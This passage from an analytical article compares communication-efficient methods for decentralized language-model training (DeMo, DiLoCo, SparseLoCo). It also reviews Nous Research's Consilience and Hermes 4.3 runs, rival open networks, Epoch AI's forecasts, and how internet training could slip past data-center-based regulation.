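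To test whether DeMo's choice of coefficients matters, From and colleagues also tried sending momentum entries chosen at random. Workers that start from the same random seed can work out the positions themselves and send only the values, which halves the traffic. Random selection beat DeMo in French-to-English translation but did poorly in image classification, where DeMo did better. DeMo also beat both random selection and AdamW in training a 1-billion-parameter language model on two nodes.

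The language-model result is the most relevant to internet training, and heavy compression probably favors DeMo further. Random selection did better at translation when it sent a half or a quarter of the entries, but it learned slowly when it sent a sixteenth or less. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, which introduced SparseLoCo, reports a similar weakness when SparseLoCo selects entries at random. When each worker sent about 3% of the entries, choosing the largest gave a loss of 2.70 and choosing at random gave 2.98.

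From and colleagues also measured traffic on a real network, with both methods set to send a sixteenth of the entries. Full synchronization used 1,070 megabits per second, DeMo 291 and random selection 152. DeMo's nominal 16-fold reduction thus came to less than 4-fold on the wire. This understates the saving per step, because the connection was holding back full synchronization. (The team says that it had nearly filled a 10-gigabit link, so the unit may really be megabytes, but the ratios would be the same.)

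The largest test used 64 nodes with four GPUs each. DeMo's loss was almost as good as AdamW's, but training took substantially longer, which From and colleagues attribute to the growing exchange of data between nodes. Random selection finished much faster but with a worse loss. The test confirms that DeMo scales badly with the number of participants, even after FlexDeMo's improvement. DeMo would not necessarily be slower than AdamW over the internet, though, because these nodes were part of a supercomputer, where full gradients can be sent quickly.

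### Compressing each step or skipping steps

DeMo's main rival is DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind, which reduces traffic by synchronizing less often. All workers start with the same parameters $w$. Each trains alone for $H$ steps, usually with AdamW, and arrives at its own version $w^i$. Its pseudo-gradient is $\Delta^i = w - w^i$. The workers average these changes and apply them with a momentum of their own:

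$$m \leftarrow \beta m + \bar{\Delta}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \alpha\left(\bar{\Delta} + \beta m\right)$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average pseudo-gradient and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shared step. With $H = 500$, the workers synchronize once every 500 steps instead of at every step. The DisTrO report says that DisTrO saves bandwidth "without amortization", meaning that every step transfers little data, whereas DiLoCo makes one large transfer every $H$ steps. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) confirms that plain DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not the peak. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in parts and lets training continue during the transfer. The workers still have to keep pace with each other, so a slow or broken machine can hold up the rest.

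DiLoCo's traffic hardly grows with the number of workers, because it can use a ring all-reduce, but adding workers makes the model worse. In the SparseLoCo paper's tests with $H = 50$, DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.81 with eight workers to 2.93 with 32, while AdamW's stayed at 2.69.

Peng and colleagues compared DeMo with DiLoCo using eight workers and found that DeMo gave better models at similar levels of compression. They also tested PowerSGD, an older method that approximates each gradient with smaller matrices, and it did about as well as DiLoCo and slightly worse than DeMo. But the comparison with DiLoCo measures DeMo's compression by counting coefficients, ignoring the space that their positions take up. For 32 coefficients per block, Peng and colleagues say that each worker sends 128 times less data and receives 16 times less. The paper's byte counts give a 21-fold reduction in data sent,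 which would mean a less than threefold reduction in data received. Counting bytes would make DeMo's lead smaller and might remove it.

*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* reports the opposite ranking, for a 512-million-parameter model with eight workers. Multiplying its message sizes by the number of synchronizations gives the total that each worker sent:

| Method | Loss | Message size | Synchronizations | Total sent |
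|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.69 | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB |
| DiLoCo, $H = 15$ | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
| DeMo | 2.83 | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB |
| SparseLoCo, $H = 15$ | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |

DeMo sent less data than DiLoCo but had a worse loss, and sending four times as much did not improve it. It also downloaded more, because its seven incoming messages per step add up to about 170 gigabytes, compared with about 146 for DiLoCo in a ring. Two of the paper's four authors work for Covenant AI, which competes with Nous, so each team found its own method better. A study by From and colleagues, who had no stake in DeMo or DiLoCo, found DeMo better at language modeling on two nodes. The ranking probably depends on the number of workers and on how carefully each team tuned the other's method.

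Combining the two approaches saves the most bandwidth. SparseLoCo, which does both, nearly matched AdamW while sending about 900 times less data. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* also combines them, adding DeMo's compression to DiLoCo. In tests on two and four nodes, this method cut traffic about 3,000-fold compared with ordinary training, with results between those of DiLoCo at $H = 128$ and at $H = 512$. That reduction is within the "three to four orders of magnitude" stated in Nous's repository, but the method relies on the amortization that DisTrO was supposed to make unnecessary.

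## What has been trained, and how far it is from the frontier

Nous first trained a sizable model across distant sites in December 2024. The model had 15 billion parameters, and Oracle, Lambda Labs, Northern Data, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster supplied the machines. VentureBeat reported that the GPUs were Nvidia H100s and that Nous showed progress live on a website. The run was more than three-quarters complete with 57 hours left, so it must have lasted at least nine days.

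The run lasted more than 11,000 training steps by Nous Research's count. Data centers joined partway through and made training faster, and failures of individual machines did no harm. That is useful evidence about reliability, but professional operators supplied all the hardware, so the run did not test home computers or connections. VentureBeat wrote that success would prove that "frontier-class" models could be trained without expensive superclusters, but Meta's largest open model at the time had 405 billion parameters, 27 times as many as the model in this run.

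### Consilience

The next run was far more ambitious. Consilience was to have 40 billion parameters and learn from 20 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic this takes:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of tokens and $C$ the compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Nous's plan came to about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Nous started the run in May 2025 on a testnet open only to approved participants and ended it early. The Psyche Foundation, a nonprofit whose Hugging Face members include Peng and Quesnelle, last updated the main Consilience model there on August 14. Nous did not give a token count when it announced the change of plan, but *Covenant-72B* lists 1.2 trillion tokens for this version. That is 6% of the planned tokens and amounts to about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute.

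The slow pace alone may explain why Nous stopped. If the run went on steadily from the testnet's opening on May 14, it processed about 150,000 tokens per second, and the full 20 trillion would have taken more than four years. Fewer than 100 H100s could have sustained that rate at the per-GPU speed reached in the DisTrO report's baseline test. The run probably used more, since GPUs in a scattered network spend some time waiting, but far fewer than the 20,000 that Quesnelle had said Nous would need to make its own Llama 4.

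Nous Research presented the end of the run as a success. It said Consilience had verified training over the internet "at significant parameter and dataset sizes" and called it the largest distributed pre-training run ever by both measures. Nous then changed course because its real aim was to produce high-quality models.

The team behind Covenant-72B, a competing project, tested Consilience alongside five other models on seven standard benchmarks. Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers each, which is about what random guessing would score. INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained over the internet with about a fifth of Consilience's compute, beat it on all seven benchmarks. So did Meta's Llama 2 7B from 2023, which took less than a third of Consilience's compute.

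These scores do not show that DeMo was at fault, because Nous had deliberately avoided text chosen to raise benchmark scores and the model missed most of its planned training. Nous also did not train a second copy with AdamW, which would have separated the effect of the optimizer from that of the data. It seems to have blamed the data at least in part, since it next began training small models on different mixtures of text to find a better one. The Psyche Foundation's page lists six of these experiments, each with about 4 billion parameters, a tenth the size of Consilience.

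### Hermes 4.3

Nous did compare Psyche with an ordinary cluster for Hermes 4.3, its first production model post-trained entirely on Psyche, in late 2025. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes training the model twice from Seed-OSS-36B, a base model by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. One run used the cluster with AdamW, and the other used 24 Psyche nodes with DisTrO. The nodes were in data centers and processed 144,000 tokens per second. All communication took place while the GPUs were computing, so Nous says Psyche was effectively as fast as the cluster.

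The Psyche version also scored better on a range of tests. Nous released the other version and its test results too, so outsiders can check the comparison. This is the best evidence that Psyche can produce a model people would want to use. However, ByteDance had already done the expensive pre-training, and Nous has said that post-training tolerates more compression than pre-training. The result supports using Psyche for post-training but leaves open whether it can train a good model from scratch.

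At that speed, the network did about 3 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, one of the largest data centers of 2025, could do 3 × 10²⁰ in training, about 10,000 times as many.

### Who can join

Before the testnet opened, Nous said it would host consumer GPUs as well as data-center ones, and that open participation would follow "over time". Someone building a PC with an RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, asked on Nous's forum about contributing. A reply on Nous's behalf, in the thread *Doing a new 5090 build*, said the testnet was taking on groups with 64 H100s for now and that smaller contributions would come later. Sixty-four H100s fill eight servers and are well beyond a hobbyist's means.

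That thread was last active in October 2025, and Nous has published no announcement since then that outsiders can join freely. Nous's forum index runs to the end of January 2026 and lists no Psyche announcement after October 9, 2025.

Other networks have gone further. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs could help train Covenant-72B without approval. The company Pluralis Research lets outsiders join a run for an 8-billion-parameter model, which it splits among the machines so that each holds only about 900 million parameters. But according to its *quick start* guide, the system routinely rejects machines outside North America, because messages to and from the other machines must take less than 80 milliseconds. When the network is full, newcomers cannot wait in line, according to the company's *startup sequence*. These limits are reasonable for an experiment, but they leave these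 networks well short of one that gets stronger with every volunteer.

### Larger runs by others in 2026

Covenant AI's 72-billion-parameter model is much better evidence for internet pre-training than Consilience. It was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text. Llama did better on five of the other six tests. The comparison is not controlled, because the two models were trained on different data, but it shows that a network open to strangers can produce a sound model like those large companies were releasing in 2023.

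The same run shows how hard it is to gather machines. Covenant AI had planned to lower the learning rate steadily, but fewer participants were active than the schedule required. Partway through, the team had to hold the rate constant for 13,500 steps so the run could last long enough to reach its token target.

Cruz, of the company Macrocosmos, argues in *Orion-100B* that almost no one can join because renting eight B200s costs about $50 an hour. Each participant also has to hold the whole model, as in Psyche, so the smallest permitted machine limits the model's size. Macrocosmos instead divides the model's layers among machines, each of which passes its results to the next. For Orion-100B, the company compressed these intermediate results 64-fold and spread a 100-billion-parameter model over 48 A100s, an older Nvidia GPU, in five American data centers.

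Training ran at about 65% of the speed of machines in one place, a good result for a method that many researchers had thought hopeless over the internet. But Macrocosmos stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. At 9,000 tokens per second, matching Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion would have taken almost four years. The claim of lower cost is true of joining Orion, but not of each operation. A complete copy of Orion runs on 16 A100s for about $20 an hour, while eight B200s cost about $50. But a B200 is about seven times as fast as an A100 in training, so the B200s provide more than three times as much computing for about two and a half times the price.

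Macrocosmos has not yet combined this method with open participation at scale. In June 2025 it launched a 15-billion-parameter run that anyone could join, but overload and attacks by participants brought the system down almost immediately. The company went back to a model a tenth the size and spent most of a year on experiments.

Open projects can also get compute without pooling strangers' computers over the internet. In September 2026, the Marin project began training a 535-billion-parameter model on GPU time donated by the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). The model uses only 23 billion parameters for each token, which reduces the compute needed. Marin publishes its code, experiments and training logs. It scheduled pre-training to end on December 1.

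| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Source of machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200s |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | GPUs from several providers |
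| Marin | 535 billion (23 billion active) | 18 trillion planned | 2.5 × 10²⁴ planned | One donor |

A single gift therefore gave Marin about five times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. It also made Marin dependent on a donor's goodwill, which is the kind of dependence Nous wants to end.

### Whether networks can reach the frontier

In a December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI considers the engineering separately from the supply of machines and is optimistic about the engineering. INTELLECT-1 saved bandwidth in only two basic ways: its participants synchronized once every 100 steps and sent each number in 8 bits. Sending only a quarter of the numbers, each in 4 bits, would allow a model eight times larger. Because larger models also need more text, training it would take about 64 times the compute. Overlapping communication with training could allow another fourfold increase in compute. Together,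 these existing techniques could support a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the scale of GPT-4.

The loss in quality also looks tolerable. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as a small Qwen model that Alibaba trained centrally at around the same time with similar compute. But training becomes less efficient as workers are added. Going from one worker to eight with DiLoCo wastes about a third of the compute, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 workers would need six times as much compute as a central cluster to reach the same result.

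The larger doubt is whether decentralized networks can get enough machines, though the trend is encouraging. The compute used in the largest decentralized runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Frontier models still use about 1,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI calculates that if both trends held, the networks would catch up in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

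The world has enough hardware for large decentralized training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of AI chips is equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. The largest single data center holds less than 2% of that, so a network could match it with one chip in fifty. Epoch AI uses two earlier projects to estimate how much computing power a network might attract. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. At that rate, a 100-day training run would total 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, comparable to GPT-4 or Llama 3. Bitcoin miners have built equipment worth about $30 billion. The same amount of money could pay for a gigawatt data center and a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for the frontier in 2025.

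Both comparisons probably make AI training over the internet look more feasible than it is. Folding@home's volunteers worked on separate pieces of a problem and did not have to exchange results every few seconds or minutes. Bitcoin's mining chips cannot train a model, so Bitcoin shows only that strangers will invest billions when a network reliably pays them in something they can sell. Nous would have to offer similar rewards and check the work, and checking is far harder for training than for Bitcoin.

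Epoch AI concludes from these examples that decentralized runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that the current growth could last three to six years. Three to six years seems too long. At 20-fold a year, a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years and a 50-fold increase about 16 months. The networks would then reach their plausible limit well before they caught up with the frontier. This strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion that training at the frontier's scale over the internet is technically feasible but unlikely to happen this decade.

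Covenant-72B, completed in 2026, used about 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience. If no one has completed a larger decentralized run since, growth over the past year was far below 20-fold. Frontier runs would now use about 3,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, assuming they kept growing fivefold a year. One slow year after several fast ones is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, since a single well-funded project could change the figure.

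Decentralized networks could be useful without reaching the frontier. Epoch AI expects better algorithms and chips to keep them from falling too far behind, and thinks they could produce larger open models than would otherwise exist. Scattered machines are better suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and having its answers scored, than to pre-training, because most of the work is generating answers, which machines can do separately. More than 800 nodes took part when Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, but the company trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster.

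### Nous's own direction

Nous has also put much of its recent effort into other work. On its list of releases, Hermes 4.3 is the latest model marked as trained on Psyche. In February 2026 the company released Hermes Agent, a program that runs on a user's server, carries out tasks and remembers what it learns. It has also released a programming model that it built on Alibaba's Qwen.

Arete-27B, from November 2026, also starts from a Qwen model. In *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026), Nous Research says it wanted to remove the Chinese government's views from the model and "reinforce Western values". On 803 test questions, the share of answers that an AI judge marked as propaganda fell from 22% to 0.9%. This required only 52.8 million tokens of training text, Razzaq (2026) reports in *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B*. Psyche could process that much in about six minutes at the speed it reached with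 Hermes 4.3.

Nous thanks companies like Alibaba for providing "the raw materials" and argues that reworking open models protects against a few labs imposing similar views on everyone. This reworking is a sensible use of a small budget, but it leaves Nous dependent on Alibaba for its starting point, as it once was on Meta. A model trained toward Western values is also different from the "neutrally aligned" models Nous set out to make.

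### Rules that depend on large data centers

Governments can track frontier training fairly easily when it happens in a few enormous data centers, or in several large ones joined by dedicated cables. Epoch AI warns that training over the internet would escape rules that rely on monitoring these sites. A participant in Covenant-72B needed only eight GPUs, too few for anyone watching large data centers to notice.

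Nous sees this as protection against censorship and licensing. People who fear that an AI system could escape human control or help someone build a weapon see it as a danger, because no one could halt the training run, or recall the model once participants had published it.

For now, both sides are mostly describing a future network. Nous approves the machines on its testnet, so it knows who operates them, and Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, a large American company. A government could approach Nous or Cloudflare. This would become harder if networks opened to anonymous owners of gaming PCs, the last stage of Macrocosmos's plan. The regulatory gap could matter long before such networks reached the frontier, because better algorithms let a training run of the same size produce a more capable model each year.
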